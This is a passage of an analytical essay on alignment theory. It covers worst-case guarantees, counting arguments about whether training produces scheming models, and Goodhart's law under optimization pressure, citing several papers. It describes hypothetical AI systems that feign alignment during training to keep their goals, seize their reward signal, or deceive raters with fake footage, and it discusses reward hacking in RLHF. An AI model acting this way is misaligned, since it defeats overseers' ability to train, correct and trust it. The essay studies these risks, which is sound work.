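| Something is optimizing against you | It is rare, but a powerful process is selecting for it |
| Most of the available options are bad | It is not far-fetched, and we should discuss how common it is |
| You want a solution that is as general as possible | Perhaps, but a solution for this case should also work in milder ones |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than expected | Perhaps, but this is where effort makes the biggest difference |
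| Many unlikely failures could each be disastrous | Each one is unlikely, but it is worth preventing them all |

He also mentioned, crediting his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, that people tend to be too optimistic when they plan.

Mary Phuong suggested dividing the list into reasons to expect things to go badly and reasons to work on cases where they do. An adversary is a reason to expect trouble, and so is having mostly bad options. The next three reasons in the table can justify studying a case that will probably never arise. Cryptographers, for instance, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that this is usually false, but a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when fewer messages are intercepted.

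The argument about where work matters most depends on how likely disaster is. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of research progress. The benefit of a little extra progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much at 50%. However, the benefit is as small at 99% as at 1%, so someone who expects disaster should work on cases that are better than expected.

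The number of possible failures also matters, even when each one is unlikely. If there are 100 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%.

A commenter on the post suggested that worst cases are also simpler to reason about than realistic ones. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that in machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem usually makes problems impossible under worst-case assumptions. One could assume the worst about a particular aspect of the environment, he said, but would have to choose among many. He had tried making a few statistical assumptions and treating everything else as worst-case, but found the assumptions unreasonable and the method too brittle. He had more confidence in assumptions based on experiments, many of which he thought would hold even for human-level AI.

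Christiano answered that this depends on the goal. He wrote that nobody can predict accurately in the worst case, but that low regret in the worst case is a sensible aim. He hoped that preventing a robot from deliberately killing people would be too, though he did not know whether it was feasible.

David Dalrymple argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make worst-case problems too easy, because even a brute-force search is then optimal. This is compatible with Steinhardt's view. If every method has the same terrible worst case, they are all optimal, but none is acceptable. A regret guarantee avoids this problem because its target depends on the data.

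### How far the parallel with learning theory goes

The criticism of learning theory was that a guarantee that covers hostile distributions must be pessimistic about natural ones. This applies most directly to infra-Bayesianism, where the worst case does range over distributions. Ingrid refuses to bet even if Omega in fact chooses its questions at random, and so gives up an expected 5 cents per round. An agent with a wider credal set can give up more. If every action might bring a reward of zero, an agent that considers all distributions possible has a target of zero. Any behaviour meets that target, so the regret guarantee would be vacuous.

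But the agent's designer chooses the hypotheses and can build structure into them. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose Ingrid's class also includes the hypothesis that each bet wins half the time. If that hypothesis is true, a low-regret version of Ingrid will learn to bet and gain close to 5 cents per round. Reasoning about the worst case does little harm if the class includes a hypothesis that describes the actual regularities, and knowledge of natural data could help designers supply one.

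The criticism applies less to logical induction. Its guarantee is relative to what efficient traders could achieve, so it doesn't have to succeed on facts without a detectable pattern, and in the long run it loses nothing on facts that have one. Ignoring structure does make it learn more slowly and use more computation.

Hedge can become impossible to run when there are too many candidate forecasters. Suppose the useful forecaster is one of 2^1,000 candidates instead of one of 1,000. The logarithm in the bound rises from 6.9 to 693, so the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds rises only tenfold, from about 186 to about 1,860. But no computer could keep track of 2^1,000 weights. As with parity functions, the obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. Someone who knew which patterns were likely could start with a much smaller set of candidates.

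Christiano's method does not consider the worst case over data distributions, so theorems about hostile distributions do not count against it. But it resembles Vapnik's decision to leave the distribution unspecified, because Christiano deliberately avoids relying on facts about what networks learn. He could therefore reject an algorithm because of a network that training would never produce. He acknowledges that the models in his stories are unrealistically simple, such as one that reasons by formal deduction from axioms. He replies that powerful models will probably take some steps of this kind, and that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning.

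The reply is reasonable, but the results can still be misread. Critics of learning theory mistakenly treated the absence of a guarantee as a prediction that networks would fail. Concluding from a failure story that an algorithm will fail in practice would be the same mistake. Christiano avoids it by claiming only that the failure is possible.

Wentworth's approach carries the opposite risk. If networks use the summaries he expects, researchers can exploit regularities that the other approaches ignore. Otherwise, methods that depend on these summaries may fail without warning, with no worst-case guarantee to fall back on.

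### Worst-case guarantees that use structure

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tries to obtain worst-case guarantees from the structure of natural data. It starts from the idea that networks organize information according to the many-layered structure of images and text. If so, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, should be able to describe a network at several levels of detail.

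They take renormalisation as their model, a set of techniques from physics for finding which details of a system still matter at larger scales. One step replaces fine detail with averages, much as Ruderman and Bialek did with blocks of pixels. A coarse description of a network might contain a single feature for "scientist", which a finer description divides into features for Einstein, Turing and others.

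Greenspan and colleagues want to choose the coarse description so that they can prove a bound on the effect of what it omits. Given the coarse features, no disturbance confined to the omitted details should change some important behaviour by more than a small amount ε. The worst case would range over disturbances inside the network, including rare and catastrophic ones. The structure of the data would be the reason to expect a small set of coarse features to be enough.

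Such a bound must cover the combined effect of the omitted details, which can be large even if each one is minor. Suppose 10,000 omitted components can each shift an output by 0.001 in either direction. The total shift is typically about 0.1 if the signs of the shifts are random, but 10 if an adversary aligns them.

Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and do not yet have a guarantee of this kind. They would prefer a strict limit on every omitted component, but they consider a probabilistic statement about how the coarse and fine components vary together to be reasonably achievable. Such a statement could miss the rare alignment that an adversary would look for. They plan to begin with artificial data whose hierarchy is known, and they acknowledge that guarantees proved in idealized cases may weaken in real systems. They also warn of features that seem to become negligible in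 a coarser description but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

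## Counting arguments about what training produces

Some alignment theorists make an argument that closely resembles the belief that large networks must overfit. They say a trained AI system will probably have the wrong goal, because many more wrong goals than right ones would lead it to behave well in training. This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because most possibilities lead to it. In 2024, two critics replied that the success of deep learning had already discredited such reasoning.

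### From good behaviour to an unintended goal

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Many different internal goals would produce good behaviour in training.
2. Few of them are the goal that the developers intended.
3. Training will therefore probably produce a system with an unintended goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an influential version about "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Such a model is robustly aligned if it pursues the base objective, the one that training rewards, and pseudo-aligned if it pursues a different objective that produces the same behaviour on the training data. If training rewards clean floors, a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible would score well, but once in use it might scatter the dust to sweep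 it again. One that aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust might start on the soil in a potted plant.

The paper concludes that "most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned". It compares this problem to classifiers failing to generalize, since many ways of classifying data also do well in training.

An unintended goal could survive further training. In the paper's example, a model crosses a grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the model only during the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. A model that understood this would have a reason to behave well in training despite having the wrong objective.

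Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a counting argument based on this possibility. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. If training rewards collecting gold coins, a non-schemer that scores well must value the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to perform well. On this argument, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so "other things equal, we should expect SGD [stochastic gradient descent] to select a schemer".

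Carlsmith does not rely on this strict form, because training might favour one class of models over another. He compares this to a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, where the ratio is a poor guide to where Bob will eat because Bob may simply prefer Mexican food. In the "hazy" version, to which he gives more weight, a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Taking other considerations into account, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own training and is somewhat more capable than people.

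### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that networks will overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all the training examples. Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 of these give the right answer to more than half of the remaining problems. If training picked one of the functions that fit the examples at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but it generalized.

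The random-label experiments suggest that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite more direct evidence from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an added reward for errors on held-out examples. These networks classified nearly all the training data correctly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. Their parameter settings were usually close to those that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby.

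Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour some. They think the hazy version of the counting argument depends on it too, since one could once have said just as naturally that a network can overfit in many ways.

The objection defeats any argument that gives all functions equal weight, but it does not show that training will produce the intended goal. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%. The failure of one argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure without positive evidence, which they describe only briefly. One reason they give is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is weak evidence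 about language models, which can already reverse an answer when one word of the question changes.

The comparison with overfitting is also imperfect, because an overfitted network gets new examples wrong, while a network with an unintended goal may still behave as intended on new examples of the same kind. Good test scores are therefore strong evidence that networks do not favour irregular functions, but much weaker evidence about which of two goals a network has learned when both would produce those scores.

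Belrose and Pope also doubt that models have definite inner goals that could be counted. They think we attribute goals to summarize behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and Belrose and Pope see no need for a fact about which of the two it is really aiming at. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a particular goal, and the same is true of training. However, the problem can be restated without mentioning goals. Two policies that agree throughout training may still differ in a situation that first arises afterwards, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

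### Counting programs instead of functions

Carlsmith notes that the set of possible goals seems to be infinite, so "count" stands loosely for a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the set. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, agrees that counting functions does not work, but replies that one should count parameter settings or programs instead, because many different settings compute the same simple function.

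As a toy example, suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes k bits to specify leaves 20 − k bits that have no effect, so 2^(20−k) different programs compute it. Suppose also that 1,002 rules fit the training data. One is the intended rule, one is a shorter proxy, and the other 1,000 are irregular.

| Rule | Number of rules | Bits needed for each | Programs for each | Share of all rules | Share of all programs |
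|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 8 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Shorter proxy | 1 | 6 | 16,384 | 0.1% | 73% |
| Irregular | 1,000 | 19 | 2 | 99.8% | 9% |

If we count rules, training almost certainly produces an irregular one. Counting programs instead makes irregular rules unlikely, which fits the evidence that networks generalize, but the most likely result is then the proxy, which is also unintended. Without the proxy, the intended rule would be the most likely result, with 67% of the programs.

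The number of rules still matters when their lengths are similar. If another 100 unintended rules also needed eight bits each, the intended rule's share would fall below 1%. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay makes a similar point by imagining a very short program that specifies only "the goal is" and leaves the rest to random bits. Almost every completion gives an unintended goal. Counting arguments can therefore be compatible with the success of deep learning, as long as they use a measure that also predicts it.

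Belrose and Pope give a second parody, this one of arguments based on simplicity. A network that returns a constant outside its training set is very simple there, so by this reasoning a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. This parody is less convincing than the first, because the network must still store the training answers. Storing the answers to the 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition.

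No measure is neutral. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the same forum, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

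One commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The reply drew an analogy with evolution, which readily produces legs. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. A selection process can therefore make a rare property common, which weakens the objection. But the analogy doesn't support optimism, because nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that makes friendly goals common.

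### Which goals are simple for a network

Once we weight goals by how easily training reaches them, the argument depends on facts about networks. Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues on networks that map a string of bits to a single bit. With random parameters, these networks computed simple functions more often than complex ones, using a complexity measure based on data compression.

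Mingard also appeals to a theorem that a function's probability falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith suspects that the theorem is nearly trivial, since any probability distribution favors simplicity in some code. He finds the experiments more informative.

An experiment with a video game bears more directly on goals. A commenter on the Belrose and Pope essay describes a 2023 paper by Langosco and co-authors, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which an agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the coin's position was random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have matched those few episodes.

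Much as in the toy table, the agent first learned a simple proxy, and a small amount of data that ruled out the proxy was enough to produce the intended behaviour. The added data worked because going right and collecting the coin require different actions once the coin moves. It would not work the same way on a schemer, which would give the desired response in the new episodes too. The agent was far too limited to scheme, so the experiment cannot show how common scheming would be among more capable models.

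Carlsmith made rough estimates of how much a preference for simplicity could help schemers. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, training could produce a model with an especially simple one. But any capable model already needs concepts such as honesty to understand its task. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes up about a millionth of its capacity, and a simpler goal could save no more than that. A schemer also has to work out that good performance serves its goal. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 successive steps of computation available, it uses 0.1% of them, a share about a thousand times the saving in parameters.

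He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, which would make scheming less likely. This is plausible but far from established, since nobody knows how strongly training would favour using fewer parameters over using less computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists similar considerations on both sides. A deceptive model can infer the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing it, so its description may be shorter, but it has to spend time looking for opportunities to defect. Deceptive models may therefore score better on description length but score worse on speed.

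More recent theory has not resolved this. Arthur Jacot's 2026 result links parameter size to circuit size, but it concerns functions in general and does not rank the goals an AI system might acquire. Hubinger has said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space of neural networks, but that researchers do not understand it well enough to do so effectively.

### A random draw, not an adversary

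In Buck Shlegeris's classification of reasons for assuming the worst, counting arguments fall under the case where most of the available options are bad. They do not require anything to select the worst option. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how common bad policies are and how strongly training favours them. If half the policies that training could find were acceptable, and training was equally likely to find any of them, it would find an acceptable one about half the time.

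Even a modest preference in training can outweigh a huge difference in the number of possible goals of each kind. Carlsmith observes that people build working cars even though most arrangements of car parts don't work. For illustration, he supposes there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 steps would cancel that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But if schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward, the preference must come from the network's inductive bias or from some drawback of scheming that lowers performance. The calculation would also change if the training process favoured policies whose faults the developers fail to notice.

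## Whether optimization pressure justifies worst-case analysis

Counting arguments treat training as something like a random draw from the policies that would score well. A different argument is that a process that searches for high scores can find failures that random draws would almost never produce. Some researchers in agent foundations give this as their reason for wanting worst-case guarantees even if natural data are easy to learn from. This argument corresponds to the case on Buck Shlegeris's list in which something is optimizing against you.

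The argument is about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people actually want. It has four steps.

1. A guarantee about average error assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.
2. An optimizer chooses its inputs instead of drawing them from that distribution.
3. Because it looks for high scores, it tends to choose inputs that the proxy overrates.
4. Errors too rare to affect the average can therefore decide the outcome, and the regularities of natural data no longer limit the damage.

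Step 1 follows from Valiant's definition, as the program that rejected small lions illustrates. The other steps depend on how large the errors are, whether anything is searching for them, and how hard the optimizer searches.

### Three versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the argument from computer security in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might construct one. Yudkowsky thinks the attacker's hostility matters less than the selection of inputs. Any process that favours unusual states may reach some that the designer never imagined.

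Yudkowsky's remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. A programmer might protect a file of passwords by hiding it, encrypting it, and hiding the key. Yudkowsky would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, so that a thief who reads the file still can't log in. Similarly, he thinks developers should build an AI to stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for approval, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve itself overnight.

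John Wentworth's version, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starts from Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded its managers for the number produced, then huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight instead. Similarly, people's ratings are a reasonable guide to which ordinary plans are good, but a powerful AI that optimized for high ratings might produce things that merely look good.

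Wentworth argues that some proxies need not fail. One of his examples is a device that leaks radio signals. Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation between the secret and the leak is zero, yet the leak reveals whether the secret is 0. Mutual information, which measures every kind of statistical dependence, is zero only when the leak reveals nothing about the secret. If an engineer ensures that it is zero, even the cleverest eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the leak. Wentworth calls definitions this robust "True Names", and he sees agent foundations as a search for the True Names of concepts such as goals and optimization.

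Scott Garrabrant makes the most general version of the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). A number drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly does.

Strong selection also magnifies small mistakes about the target. Suppose we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499. It will be near 0 about as often as near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes little difference. But if we draw a million numbers, the one farthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the one farthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. Garrabrant considers certainty about an AI's safety an impossibly high standard, but he wants a formal understanding as thorough as the one engineers have of steam engines.

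### Training error as a proxy

Learning theory already deals with one case of Goodhart's law. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a learner optimizes its accuracy on the training data as a proxy for its accuracy on new data, and overfitting is a failure of this proxy. Uniform convergence is a worst-case guarantee against such failures, because it ensures that no hypothesis is much less accurate on new data than on the training data.

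Deep learning shows that a proxy can remain useful under strong optimization even without a worst-case guarantee. Networks that fit all their training images still did well on new ones, although Tom Goldstein's experiments found nearby parameter settings that fit the training images almost as well but failed on new ones. Gradient descent selected for a high training score without favoring the settings where that score most overstated performance on new images.

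That search was over hypotheses, and the test images still came from the same distribution as the training images. The argument from optimization concerns a search over inputs or plans, so if it succeeds, it justifies considering the worst input or plan, but not the worst distribution of training data. It therefore does not answer the critics of distribution-free theory. The no-free-lunch theorems do not make analysis of the worst input or plan hopeless, because they concern labels that follow no pattern.

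### How much selection amplifies a rare failure

Suppose one plan in a million has a hidden fault that gives it a higher score than any sound plan. A plan picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, but if someone scores a million independently drawn plans and takes the best, the probability of getting a faulty one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Choosing the best of n candidates amplifies the probability of any event by at most a factor of n. The chosen candidate can be faulty only if at least one of the n is faulty, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single candidate. If a developer accepts a 1% risk and chooses among 100 plans, it is enough for faults to be rarer than one in 10,000. With a million plans, the threshold is one in 100 million. Bounded selection therefore requires faults to be proportionately rarer but not absent, and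 regularities in natural data can still help make them rarer.

The developer also has to know that faults are rare enough. If k random tests reveal no fault, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/k. Keeping the risk of choosing a faulty plan to 1% then takes about 30,000 tests without a failure when there are 100 plans to choose from, and about 300 million when there are a million. Testing is realistic for weak selection but soon becomes impractical as selection gets stronger.

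The limit of n applies only to an optimizer that samples blindly and keeps the best result. A search that uses information about its target can amplify a probability by far more than the number of steps it takes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradients to search for text that a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) would score highly. After 1,000 steps per search, their best result was a text that the language model Llama 2-chat would produce with a probability of about 10^−582, which nobody could have found by sampling from Llama. A small failure rate on random inputs therefore gives little assurance against such searches.

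The number puzzle that opens Garrabrant's essay suggests a further qualification. The number 82,000 contains only the digits 0 and 1 when written in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. A rough probability estimate makes it extremely unlikely that any number above 1 has this property in bases 2 to 6, but nobody has proved that none does. A commenter objected that if no such number exists, a superintelligence can't find one either. Optimization amplifies faults that exist among the available options, but not a person's doubt about whether any exist. If a developer is 99% sure that a design has no faults, even an unlimited search leaves the risk at 1%.

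### Light and heavy tails

The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. We can write an option's score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the proxy's error. Options with a high score tend to have a high value, a large positive error, or both. Which of these dominates depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function.

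The following table assumes that values have a standard normal distribution and are independent of the errors. The errors are also standard normal in one column and heavy-tailed in the other, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

| Number of candidates | Average value of the top scorer, normal errors | Average value of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
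| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When errors are normal, an option with a very high score most likely has both a high value and a large error, so more selection keeps helping. When errors are heavy-tailed, the largest of a million is typically around 1,000, while almost all the values lie between −5 and 5. The option with the largest error then wins, and that option's value is about what a random choice would give.

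Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If errors are independent of value and light-tailed enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options grows without limit as the required score rises. If the errors' tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of the selected options instead returns to that of unselected options. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the harm, because the optimizer ends up doing as well as it would have without optimizing. It does worse only if errors tend to be larger where value is low.

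El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be. If the errors follow a power law and the correlation between score and value is ρ, their rule of thumb is to select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, this means selecting at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The corresponding rule for normal errors is far more lenient, and with a correlation of 0.99 it would allow selecting about one option in 50 billion.

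### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Because the reward model makes errors, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original one.

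Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from that model. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x³, so only one response in 10¹² has an error above 10,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average reward by about 15 with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the errors were standard normal, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2.

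The penalty fails here because it limits the average change in behaviour, which still allows a huge change in the probability of a rare event if the event remains fairly rare. In the example, the policy makes certain responses a billion times more likely. Best-of-n sampling would need at least a billion candidates to do the same. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find such a policy, since that depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. But a bound can introduce other errors. If a developer caps the reward of a stock-trading program, the reward will not reflect the full size of the largest gains and losses.

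### Errors that depend on value

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that error and value are independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Value is standard normal, and the errors are normal with a variance of 4 for options whose value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from options in that middle range with large errors. The paper gives the limiting average value as 0, but it works out to 1, because options with values near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops increasing the average value.

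Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence. When value and error are jointly normal, the average value of the options with a high score m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the value, b that of the error, and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which ensures that value rises with the score. If we drop this assumption and set a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of value. However, this proxy points in the wrong direction even on ordinary data, so a developer could discover the problem by testing.

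In the other case, the tests would have to reach extreme scores. Value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the largest errors occur where value is lowest. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average value of about 1/10,000. If the chance is 1/x³, their average value is about 1/1,000,000. A lighter tail makes the result worse in this example because an option then needs a lower value to have such a large error.

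These results qualify steps 3 and 4 of the argument. An optimizer may favour overrated options and still improve the outcome, so errors in a proxy are not enough to predict failure. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing how large the errors become at extreme scores and whether they coincide with low value. Ordinary test data contain few examples that would show either.

### Where the search for errors comes from

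In computer security, the pressure usually comes from a human adversary. For AI, Arbital's *AI safety mindset* attributes it to the AI's pursuit of its own objective. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes the reward signal it receives. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would train it by controlling the signal. But his student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is defined only to maximize that signal.

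In another example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Arbital replies that the AI could earn much more reward by encrypting long streams of zeros and then revealing the key, because the streams would look random at first and then compress to almost nothing. Nobody in either example wants the AI to fail, and the same article acknowledges that a well-designed AI would not be an adversary.

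The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that this reasoning fits only certain designs. In one such design, an actor proposes plans and tries to get high scores from a grader, so it has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. But an agent could want diamonds, for example, without wanting a high output from the part of itself that evaluates plans for making them. It would then have no reason to search for plans that fool its evaluator. People don't usually plan by looking for whatever idea would seem most convincing to them, and many would avoid doing so if they knew their judgement was fallible.

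Critics of this view reply that planning normally involves searching for options with a high estimated value. During training, an agent may learn to avoid the imitation diamonds it has encountered. In a new environment, it might find an easier kind of imitation that its evaluator accepts, and pursue it because it looks like an excellent source of diamonds. Defenders answer that a mistake in the evaluator gives the agent an opportunity to go wrong but no particular reason to do so. The disagreement depends on how future agents will plan, so mathematics alone can't settle it. Turner's objection has less force against RLHF, where the training process itself rewards whatever the reward model scores highly.

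Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the critique of counting arguments, similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that computer security involves attackers who study a system to break it, but nothing comparable drives the training of a neural network. Gradient descent does not model its designers or look for ways to defeat them. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that security thinking would be appropriate if someone had built one.

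There is good reason not to treat training as hostile, but gradient descent does select for a high score, and when the score contains errors, this can make them more common. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, an indifferent optimizer ends up with options of average value, while a hostile one would pick the worst option available. Analysing the worst input therefore overstates the danger from an indifferent process, unless large errors and low value go together.

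### Low and high stakes

Whether rare errors matter also depends on how much harm one error can do. Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes situations, in which any small number of decisions matters little, from high-stakes ones, in which a single decision could do irreversible harm. In a low-stakes situation, good average performance over time is enough, and developers can keep retraining a system on its recent mistakes.

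Regret guarantees suit low-stakes decisions. A limit like Hedge's on the expected number of extra errors would be acceptable for a program that recommends films. It would be worthless if any single error could be a disaster, because it doesn't restrict when the errors occur or which decisions they affect.

Low stakes help only if people can eventually recognise the mistakes. In Christiano's story about cameras, the AI shows its raters convincing fake footage, and retraining on their ratings would reinforce the deception. Many small, unnoticed errors can also add up to a large one.

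The case for worst-case analysis is strongest when high stakes are combined with strong selection, because disastrous plans must then be extremely rare. Suppose a system will make 10,000 irreversible decisions, choosing the best of 1,000 plans each time, and its developers accept a 1% risk of any disaster. By the limit on best-of-n selection, it is enough for fewer than one plan in a billion to be disastrous. Confirming this by random testing would take about three billion tests without a failure, even if the test plans resembled the real ones perfectly. The developers would need other evidence, such as a proof about how the system works or a design that makes disastrous plans impossible.

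### Over-optimization in trained systems

Experiments confirm that optimizing an imperfect score can reduce real performance. In an early example Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, an agent trained on a racing game earned a high score without finishing the course.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model's responses against the imitations. The large model's scores rose at first but eventually fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. This is direct evidence for step 3, though the "true" value in the experiment was also the output of a network.

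Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails, which would be a natural explanation. The rewards that one open model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. A smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B gave a similar result on 30,000 random token sequences, though Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous. Even the extremely improbable text that a guided search found had a reward of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

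If errors in reward models were light-tailed and independent of value, more optimization would always help, which contradicts Gao and his co-authors' result. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors and value are dependent, perhaps because responses with large errors activate features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Two small models are not enough to decide between these explanations, but the measurements suggest that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

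Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that developers of general-purpose AI must limit optimization. They argue that every trained model departs somewhat from its developers' intentions, and that nobody can determine in advance how much optimization will turn this departure into a serious failure. They also think it plausible that strong optimization reduces value by default. The mathematical results do not establish this, because the outcome depends on tail behavior and statistical dependence that nobody has measured for such systems. Gao and his co-authors found that over-optimization followed fairly regular curves, so its onset may sometimes be predictable. But they could plot those curves only because they had the "true" score, which developers lack when trying to satisfy human preferences.

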